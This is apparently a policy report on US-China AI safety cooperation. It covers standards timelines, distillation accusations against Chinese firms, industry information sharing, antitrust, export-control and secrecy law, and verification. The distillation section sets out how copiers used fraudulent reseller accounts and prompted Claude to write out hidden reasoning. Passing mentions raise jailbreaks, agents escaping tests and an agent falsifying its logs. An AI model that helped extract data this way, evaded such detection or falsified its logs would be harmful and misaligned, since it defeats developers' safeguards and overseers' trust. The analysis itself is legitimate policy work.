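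The standard on red teaming shows how standards can lag behind AI development. SC 42 registered the project in April 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, still listed it at an early stage in August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 between those dates. SC 42's Chinese-led working group lists artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, as a possible topic for five or more years ahead.

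SC 42 has chosen to issue its testing series as technical specifications, a somewhat faster format that needs approval from the committee's participating members but not from ISO's whole membership. The working group still has to reach agreement first, which often takes longer than the votes.

A shared test protocol, like the ones behind the safety institutes' joint tests, can be much quicker to agree than an international standard, because only the institutes running the test need to approve it. The institutes ran and published their first joint exercise within two months. American and Chinese testers might need longer, but they would not have to wait for dozens of other countries. But a protocol lacks a standard's legal weight, and either side could drop it after a quarrel. Other countries would also have no say in a test that might later affect their companies.

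Standards and protocols would work best together. A standard could cover what changes slowly, such as definitions, the fields of an incident report and the settings that every tester must disclose. The protocol would contain the current test questions and settings. For example, the standard could require testers to state the maximum length of an answer, while the protocol set that maximum for this year's models. Once the test no longer suited newer models, the institutes could replace the protocol without another international vote. SC 42 already has formal links with MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, so it has some experience of working with groups that move faster than it does.

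Under this division of labour, it makes sense for Part 8 to leave out figures, provided that someone else supplies them. American testers could take them from the network of AI safety institutes. China is outside that network, so the two countries would need to agree on common figures separately.

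## The dispute over copied models and what companies tell each other

American AI developers say that Chinese competitors have copied abilities from their models on a huge scale. In September 2026 three US government agencies accused six companies by name of doing this, and China denied it. The dispute matters for safety because companies hold most of the information that rivals could usefully exchange, and a company that thinks a competitor is copying its products is reluctant to tell it anything. Whether that reluctance is justified depends on how much the shared information would help a competitor copy a model.

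### How one model learns from another

The alleged method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how competitors do it without permission.

Anthropic doesn't offer its model Claude commercially in China, so copiers get access through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of other customers. Once they have access, copiers send tens of thousands of variations of prompts aimed at one skill, such as data analysis, and save the answers.

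Answers that include the model's reasoning are more useful to copiers because they show how to reach a solution. Many developers hide their models' full reasoning, so copiers have asked Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

Finally, the copier trains a second model to produce the same text. For each word in a saved answer, training reduces a penalty:

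penalty = −log(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the second model gives to the word the first model wrote. As training raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.8, the penalty falls from about 2.3 to about 0.2. The copier can also have the first model score the second model's answers and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude this way.

The second model learns skills that the saved answers demonstrate, but it does not receive the first model's weights and usually remains weaker overall. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models.

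Most safeguards do not transfer to a copied model. Filters that check questions and answers run on the original company's computers, so the copier never gets them. The copy could learn to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the copier saved refusals and trained on them. Kratsios accuses copiers of deliberately stripping out protections, though they can lose most protections just by not collecting them. A copier can also choose which behaviour to add. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

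### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic reported on 23 February that three Chinese companies had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, censorship-safe replies | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
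| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision | The data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | The data and the timing fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

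In April Kratsios told federal agencies that mostly Chinese actors were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he said the company had developed it by distilling Fable, a recent Anthropic model.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (US intelligence, cyber defence and federal police agencies) made the most detailed official accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development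 strategy, and they dispute DeepSeek's well-known claim that it trained a model for $5.6 million because that figure leaves out the cost of the copied data.

The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is not a claim that Beijing directed them.

### How good is the evidence?

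Anthropic gives specifics about the campaigns and says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. But it did not publish the account records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns to argue for the export controls it has long supported.

The advisory names many more models and methods, but some of its details don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They list GPT-5 among those models, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that people can query without an account. These mistakes are a reason to treat the individual claims with care, but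 they don't show that the main charge is false.

China's Commerce Ministry answered the claims about Kimi K3 in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This argument is weak because a copier can add skills late in training and, according to Anthropic, can switch to a new model within a day.

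After the September advisory, the ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It also described distillation as common practice worldwide. Distillation is common, but few companies would say the same of using thousands of fake accounts. American developers who train on the outputs of a Chinese open-weight model have usually downloaded it with its developer's permission.

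The law is less clear than either government suggests. Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms of service, which is mainly a matter of contract. Copyright offers little help, because American law requires a human author and a model wrote the answers. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It allows people to study a product they obtained honestly, but not to acquire secrets through misrepresentation. A company could argue that using fake accounts and tricks to expose hidden reasoning was improper, but it would be harder to argue that answers it sells to millions of customers are secret.

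Even Treasury Secretary Bessent left open the possibility that some distillation is legal. According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*, he said sanctions would be an option when covert campaigns "cross the line into IP theft".

### What a copier could use

Companies have good reason to keep some safety information from a suspected copier, but the risk varies greatly from one kind to another:

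| Information | Example | Use to a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Incident summary | When an agent escaped from a test, what it attacked and how to block it | Almost none |
| Jailbreak report | A prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden reasoning | A way to extract data until the company fixes the flaw |
| Safeguard design | How a filter recognises dangerous requests or suspicious accounts | Little for training a model, but a lot for avoiding detection |
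| Reasoning traces | A model's written thinking on thousands of problems | High, because it is ready-made training data |
| Training recipes | The mixture of data, the reward rules and the settings | High, because it saves costly experiments |

The amount of information matters as much as the kind. The smallest campaign in Anthropic's account involved over 150,000 exchanges. An incident report that quoted 30 exchanges would contain less than one five-thousandth as many, and those 30 would show a model going wrong.

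Jailbreak reports have little commercial value, but companies need to be careful about when they share them. Kratsios accuses copiers of using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, so a report of an unfixed jailbreak could help them even though it contains nothing they would want to train on. A company could safely share the report after fixing its own model, and the report could still be useful because the other side's models might have the same flaw.

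Companies should separate the safeguard designs they can share from those they need to keep secret. For example, a company could show a rival how to filter requests about pathogens without revealing how it spots fake accounts. A company can also lose legal protection for a trade secret by disclosing it to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. An American company might struggle to enforce a confidentiality agreement in China, so it should share only designs it would be willing to see published.

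Reasoning traces are the hardest case because they are useful both for safety work and for copying a model. If an agent falsified its logs, its written reasoning might show whether it intended to deceive anyone or had misunderstood the task. Developers who hide reasoning from copiers also hide it from outside safety researchers. A short extract or summary would usually be enough for a report to a rival.

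Defences against copying can also interfere with safety testing. The agencies advise companies to watch for accounts that run around the clock and to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers or a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The Next Web objects that innocent customers could unknowingly get worse answers. A Chinese institute that sent thousands of similar test questions to a closed American model would look much like a copier. Unless the company had agreed to the test beforehand, the results might reflect its defences more than the model.

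### What American companies tell each other

American developers exchange information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the voluntary agreement that all six signed in March 2025.

Under the agreement, members may report three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, threats such as attempts to break into a company's systems, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. These capabilities include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous action.

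The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A company that receives a new jailbreak may use it to test its own model, improve its filters or create examples that train the model to resist it. It may not use the information for general product development. In principle this protects trade secrets, but a sender would find it hard to prove that a competitor had learned something more general from a report.

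Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the information-sharing arrangement to produce guidance and test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The forum says this has made members' models safer but gives no figures. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is considering exchanges with governments.

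The forum separates this voluntary exchange from formal incident reports to a government, and warns that companies will tell each other less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting duties. Companies might also stop giving informal warnings if they thought Washington would pass them to Beijing, so the American-Chinese incident channel would do better to rely on separate reports that companies write knowing who may read them.

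By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to help detect copying, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). One company may see only a few hundred requests from an account, but several companies can recognise the whole copying campaign by combining what they see.

### The limits of antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company can probably warn its competitors about a jailbreak legally, but if companies agreed to delay their new models for more testing, a court might treat that as an illegal agreement to restrict supply.

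Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that antitrust uncertainty is now a central reason developers don't work together more. Chris Meserole, the forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article recommends legislation its authors helped develop, and it acknowledges that rivalry also discourages cooperation. But the Justice Department itself says the withdrawal of general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 left industry without guidance.

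Lawyers could ask the government for an opinion on each project, but an answer often takes months. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the legal risk may deter companies from joint testing and shared research even when the benefits are clear.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said they did not see antitrust law as a barrier to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress protected such sharing by law. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill for AI. It would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays in good faith, but only if they do so to address listed dangers such as weapons, loss of control and distillation by China. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay.

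The bill would make it easier for American companies to act together, but it would do little to help them exchange information with Chinese companies. It lists China among four "covered nations" and treats AI theft by those nations as one of the dangers, so a company that wanted to share information with Alibaba would find little legal reassurance in it. Companies could also use safety as a pretext for slowing down a competitor, so the requirement to prove good faith is important.

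### Information sharing and analysis centres

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets organisations in one industry warn each other about threats. Finance, energy and healthcare already have them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend an ISAC or something similar for AI. They consulted more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among measures for AI security. Some of the authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, a conflict of interest the study discloses.

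If an American developer found that a particular file could make its agents ignore their instructions, it would send a report to the centre. Analysts there would remove the company's name and anything about how the model works, then tell members how to spot and block the attack. Gekker and colleagues suggest different levels of access, strict limits on use and legal protection for good-faith reports. They also put speed ahead of completeness, since a flaw may matter for only a few months before new models replace the old ones.

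Rival states would probably not share a single centre. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, and a centre with Chinese members would hold information that could help someone steal it. Two national centres could still exchange edited warnings. In the example, American analysts could describe the dangerous file to their Chinese counterparts without revealing whose agents had failed or how often. The companies would not have to deal with each other directly, which matters when one has accused the other of fraud.

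### What Chinese developers already give away

No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and no comparable exchange between American and Chinese developers appears to be public. Some Chinese companies, including MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), signed the Seoul commitments, and some had staff who worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But neither document sets up a way for them to report a jailbreak to an American competitor.

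Chinese developers nevertheless publish much that American companies keep secret. Americans can distil China's open-weight models without asking, just as CAISI tested them. DeepSeek has also published technical reports on how it built its models. According to Asia Times, Chinese companies save computing power partly through two known techniques: mixture of experts, which uses only the relevant parts of a model for each query, and sparse attention, which concentrates on the relevant parts of a text. American engineers can study both in open Chinese models.

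This weakens the idea that valuable knowledge flows only from the United States to China, but it doesn't provide the safety information the incident channel needs. Outsiders cannot learn from a model's weights which failures the company noticed during training, what an agent did inside the company's offices or which tests it skipped. American testers can find some faults in an open model, but only after anyone else can download it too.

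### Does mistrust rule out cooperation?

Mistrust makes direct cooperation between companies unlikely. An American developer that has accused Moonshot of using fake accounts will not invite Moonshot's engineers to a confidential meeting. Moonshot would also have reasons to stay away. If Kimi K3 did learn from Fable, a warning about Fable's faults might be especially useful to Moonshot, but the company could hardly ask for one without appearing to admit the copying.

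The governments have kept talking despite the dispute. Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue in May 2026, a few weeks after the White House first alleged industrial-scale copying. In September Bessent proposed the incident channel 12 days after the three agencies published their advisory, although he had also threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that such a channel requires only that both sides recognise they share some vulnerabilities, not that they have strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, warned in the same article that private companies were missing from the arrangement.

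Withholding incident summaries would do nothing to stop copying, because companies that copy models get their data by querying them. A summary explaining how to contain a runaway agent would not help a Chinese company build a better agent. There is a much stronger case for keeping reasoning traces, training recipes and methods of detecting fake accounts secret, and a useful exchange could leave all of these out.

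Anthropic's warning is also a reason to share some safety knowledge. If copied models have dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, Americans have more reason to want the copiers to add their own. An American company could explain how it tests whether a model refuses requests for help with pathogens, and supply examples of good refusals to harmless versions of such requests. Copiers could train on those examples too, but the examples would teach their models to refuse.

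## Export controls and secrecy laws

American export law usually allows American companies to help Chinese developers add safeguards. It does not restrict published research, and it seldom requires a licence for other safety information unless the recipient is on a trade blacklist or the information could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Chinese law gives officials more discretion, so Chinese researchers have more trouble telling in advance what they may send abroad.

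### What an American may tell a Chinese counterpart

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover goods, software and "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, excludes any other information. The regulations therefore probably cover an unpublished account of how to train a content filter, but not a warning that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, because nobody needs the warning to develop, produce or use an item.

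Even information subject to US export controls often needs no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists sensitive items, and anything it regulates but does not list is classed as EAR99. Americans can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence. The list has no entry specifically for AI safety methods.

The rules don't cover published information, except for some encryption software and firearm designs. Information counts as published once the public can get it, for example from a website, and is free to pass it on. A researcher who intends to make a manuscript's contents public may also send it to a foreign co-author or editor before publication.

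Fundamental research has its own exclusion, which covers results that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it, so a university team can discuss an unfinished study of jailbreaks with colleagues in Shanghai. If the company funding the study could suppress the results to protect its products, the exclusion would not apply until the company gave up that right. The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so secret source code that a company lends to the project stays subject to export rules.

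When an American company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign employee in the United States, even in conversation, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China but later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and a Chinese citizen with an American green card does not count as foreign. A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same information to that country would need one, so the rule doesn't affect most safety work.

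Export controls often depend more on the recipient than on the information. BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items under the EAR, usually including EAR99 items. BIS often reviews licence applications with a "presumption of denial", which amounts to an export ban in most cases, according to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025). The list includes Huawei, Z.AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host the 2024 meeting where scientists proposed five red lines for AI.

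US export controls do not restrict sharing published information or fundamental research, even with organisations on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that a collaboration limited to fundamental research does not need a licence under the Entity List. Huawei employees could therefore work with Americans on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but an American company would probably need a licence to send Huawei the unpublished design of a safeguard.

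In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. After trade talks with China, it suspended the extension until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). Anyone dealing with such a company has to check whether the extension is back in force.

Other laws protect the most dangerous knowledge. The State Department controls technical data about weapons and normally refuses licences to export it to China. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret, and the government applies it even to designs that private individuals work out themselves. Officials may not reveal classified test results unless the responsible agency declassifies them. BIS restricts what Americans may do anywhere in the world to support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, so sharing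 a biological test set could be illegal even if each question seemed harmless.

### Controls on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the first American export control on model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, except those whose weights anyone could download. The control also applied to models that foreigners trained abroad on American chips, and to altered versions of them.

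In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS removed 4E091, the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports.

No American export control now applies specifically to model weights. Secret weights are probably still subject to the Export Administration Regulations as technology or software not on the control list, so a company would need a licence to send them to Z.AI, which is on the Entity List, but perhaps not to a Chinese laboratory that isn't. The law therefore does less than most people would expect to keep weights, the most sensitive item in any exchange, out of China, and companies protect them mainly because they are valuable.

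### Does the November 2026 rule affect safety exchange?

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that removed the weights control, is mainly about chips. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could rent time on the same chips in other countries. The rule requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

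The data centre rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low, since the Biden framework let companies export more than twice as much in a single order without a licence.

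The rule covers chips, servers, and related software and technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It does not restrict incident warnings, test scores or research papers, but it could still affect a joint test in a data centre outside the United States. Testing one model usually takes far fewer than 760 chips, but the limit applies to the total computing power that Chinese customers use at the centre, so even a small test could take place in a centre that needs a licence. Holland & Knight notes that computing power a foreign customer uses to supply AI models to a Chinese company may also count. Testers could avoid the problem by using computers in the United States. Joint work on checks built into advanced chips would be harder to arrange, because export controls also cover the chips' designs.

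WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. A bill to widen BIS's powers has not become law. The earlier advice still suggests that a Chinese institute may send questions to a closed American model, since the weights and code stay with the company. But BIS has already made one exception to that advice and could make another.

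The Treasury was involved in both the rule and the incident channel. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting China's access to computing power while he led the AI safety talks with Beijing.

### What a Chinese researcher may send abroad

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, protects information whose disclosure could harm national security or interests. Its categories include defence, diplomacy, and science and technology. Government bodies classify the information at one of three levels, which normally keep it secret for up to 10, 20 or 30 years respectively. If it is unclear whether something is a state secret, the national or provincial secrecy authority decides. The revised law also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets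 but could do some harm if leaked. A state laboratory's unpublished test results could easily count as work secrets.

The greatest danger for a researcher is that officials may classify information after someone has shared it. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database about Chinese oil wells. His defenders said officials had classified it only after the sale. China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, widens the risk because it also covers documents and data that are not state secrets but relate to national security or interests.

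China's data rules are clearer. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before it sends abroad "important data" or personal information on more than a million people. Since March 2024, it has had to treat data as important only if the authorities have said it is. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither important data nor personal information, so most test scores should qualify. However, the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law enforcement agency without permission. If a Chinese company's AI agent attacked an American hospital, for example, the company would need permission to send the logs to the FBI.

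China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. A 2020 revision added "information defence" technology and several kinds of AI, including speech recognition and personalised recommendations. The catalogue does not mention safeguards for language models, but a filter that detects attacks might count as information defence. To export a restricted technology, a company first asks the provincial commerce department for approval to negotiate, which can take 30 working days, and then applies for the licence, which can take another 15. The two steps together can take nine weeks, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

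China's strictest rules for safety information cover flaws in software and network equipment and took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless the authorities approve. They also may not tell any foreign organisation or individual about an undisclosed flaw, except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found a serious flaw in OpenAI's software could tell OpenAI, but not Anthropic or the American AI safety institute.

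In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that runs on servers all over the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

The two-day rule also affects what Americans can safely share. If an American company told a Chinese developer about a flaw in the developer's product, the Chinese government would soon know too. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry shares such reports with bodies connected to China's main intelligence agency. An agency that learns of a flaw before users have installed the fix can use it to break into their computers.

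### Four items under both systems

The table gives the likely answer when an American developer sends each item to an unlisted Chinese company, and when a Chinese developer sends it to an American one.

| Item | American law | Chinese law | Who could approve a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation method | Free | Almost certainly free | Approval hardly ever necessary |
| Unpublished jailbreak | Probably free | Legal to tell the model's developer; possibly illegal to tell other foreigners | BIS; in China, no clear route for private disclosure |
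| Cyber-capability test result | A score is free unless classified; logs with working attacks may need a licence | A score is probably free unless officials consider it secret; logs may reveal undisclosed flaws | BIS or the agency that classified it; the secrecy authorities or the Cyberspace Administration |
| Source code of a safeguard | Regulated, but probably needs no licence | May need a licence if the catalogue covers it | BIS; the provincial commerce department |

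The exclusion covers only public information, such as the published method. If the American evaluator also explained unpublished elicitation techniques in a private call, the usual export rules would apply. The explanation would probably still not need a licence unless the other person worked for a listed organisation.

It is unclear in both the United States and China how the rules apply to a jailbreak, because they are mainly about software and a jailbreak may be only a paragraph of text. BIS controls some technology for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. A clever prompt can do something similar to an AI agent, but calling the prompt software would be a stretch. Even if the controls did apply, BIS exempts anyone who is reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it. In China, much depends on whether a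 chatbot counts as a "network product" and whether answering a dangerous question counts as a "vulnerability". A flaw that let outsiders take over an agent would fit those terms better than one that only let users get offensive jokes from a chatbot.

American export law can make it easier to publish a jailbreak than to disclose it privately to the developer, although private disclosure would be much safer for everyone. A researcher who posts a jailbreak on a public website has published it, so export rules no longer apply. Sending it privately to a Chinese developer on a US export restriction list, so that the developer can fix its model, might require a licence.

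Whether export controls cover a test result depends on how much detail the developer includes. A summary such as "The model completed 30 percent of our simulated attacks" contains nothing needed to build or use an attack tool, but a full log might contain working code for breaking into real software. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has a licence exception for some cybersecurity tools, but it does not extend to Chinese government bodies, so such a log would be especially hard to send to a Chinese official.

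The source code is software, so the exclusion for information that is not "technology" does not cover it. A developer could avoid American licensing by publishing the code, unless it contained regulated encryption. A Chinese developer might need a licence even to publish, because posting restricted technology on a public website also sends it abroad.

If the Chinese recipient were on the Entity List, the American developer would need a licence to share the safeguard code and perhaps the jailbreak. It could still share the published method without one.

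### What NASA's experience shows

Congress has gone beyond licensing to restrict space cooperation with China. Since 2011, its annual spending laws have included the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can get an exception if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress, normally 30 days in advance, that the activity carries no risk of passing on information that affects national or economic security. It must also certify that it will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

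The exception has worked for narrow scientific exchanges. NASA used it in 2019 to coordinate observations of a Chinese spacecraft on the far side of the Moon, and in 2023 to let researchers it funds apply for Chinese moon rocks. In 2021, NASA also exchanged orbital data with China to keep their spacecraft around Mars from colliding. The Mars exchange resembles an AI incident warning because each side needed to know where the other's spacecraft was, but not how it worked.

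The ban has also led officials to block legal exchanges. In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center refused to let Chinese citizens attend a conference on planets outside the solar system, and several American astronomers said they would boycott it. Wolf wrote to NASA that his law restricted only bilateral work, not a conference with scientists from many countries, and NASA reversed its decision. The officials had applied the ban more broadly than Congress wrote it, probably because they were unlikely to be punished for excluding too many people.

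The Wolf Amendment could affect talks on AI because it covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, directed by Michael Kratsios. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the White House office had broken the law by taking part in talks with Chinese officials. A few weeks earlier, the Justice Department had concluded that Congress could not constitutionally forbid this kind of diplomacy. The ban does not name the State Department, the Treasury or the American AI safety institute, so they can talk to China without a certificate.

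A similar ban for AI would do more harm. NASA can plan a loan of moon rocks months ahead, but an official who had to wait 30 days could not warn Beijing about a runaway AI agent in time. The "no risk" test is also too strict, since almost any useful warning reveals something. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader law that would have forbidden Americans to collaborate with Chinese organisations on AI research. It would have put even joint work intended for publication at risk.

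### Security, uncertainty and possible remedies

There is a good security case for these laws when the information itself is dangerous. An American engineer may not know that a Chinese company works for the military, or that a test log contains an attack Chinese intelligence agencies would want. Having to apply for a licence makes the engineer ask someone who might know. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about reporting undisclosed flaws to American institutions, since American intelligence agencies also collect and use them.

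The complaint that the law is uncertain is strongest for items between these extremes. Wilful violations of American export law can bring 20 years in prison, and a company gains little from telling a competitor about a jailbreak, so its lawyer will say no unless sharing is clearly legal. The law hasn't stopped ordinary research, since American and Chinese laboratories still publish papers together. It probably deters private warnings most, and publication can't replace them.

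A company can already ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but BIS warns that nobody may rely on one as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. For safety information, that is often the main question. A licence would give more certainty, but only for the exchange it covers. BIS could improve on both by publishing worked examples for AI, as it already does for university research. This would cost little and need no new law.

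A safe harbour would protect anyone who stayed within stated limits, without requiring them to ask permission first. BIS has created something close to one before. After it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could still speak at standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. BIS eventually stopped applying its rules to unlisted technology and some other low-risk items when people release them to develop a standard they intend to publish. American experts can therefore discuss most test methods with Chinese colleagues in SC 42, the international committee on AI standards.

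BIS could write a similar exclusion for AI safety. It might cover facts needed to contain an incident or fix a fault, if the sender reports them to a named contact and leaves out weights, source code and working attacks. Excluding this information from the EAR would be better than creating a licence exception, because most licence exceptions don't apply to listed organisations. An exclusion would let an American company warn Huawei or Z.AI about a runaway agent as readily as it could warn Alibaba.

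An American safe harbour would not protect anyone in China. Beijing could add a designated American incident contact to the foreigners who may be told about undisclosed flaws, and tell companies in writing which facts about an incident are not state secrets. It may be reluctant to do so, because vague secrecy laws give officials more power than precise ones. The easiest place to start would be the message form for the incident channel. Lawyers in both governments could approve its fields in advance, so that in an emergency officials would need permission only to share facts the form did not cover.

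## Ways to check safety claims without revealing the model

Several techniques let an outsider check a claim about an AI model without seeing its weights, so export and secrecy laws matter less. One of these techniques can also hide the outsider's test from the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that two outside evaluators had tested a closed Google model in this way. Rival states would find such a test harder to arrange, mainly because they would not trust the same computers.

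### Confirming a claim

Bucknall and colleagues point out that confirming a claim about a model reveals less than exploring the model to find out what it can do. For example, if a developer says its model gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1 percent of the questions in an agreed test, the evaluator only needs to learn whether that is true.

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal an exact score. An evaluator who can choose a new cutoff for each question ("Is the score above 50? Above 75?") can work out any whole-number score from 0 to 100 in seven questions, because seven yes-or-no answers have 128 possible combinations. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions, and how many there will be, before the check begins.

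Arms control experts have faced the same problem with warheads. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead must show inspectors that the object is real, but a full measurement would reveal its design. An information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with a reference and reports only whether the object passes. An ideal system would pass every real warhead, raise an alarm at every fake and reveal nothing else, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). The reference must also be genuine, because any fake that matches a fake reference will pass.

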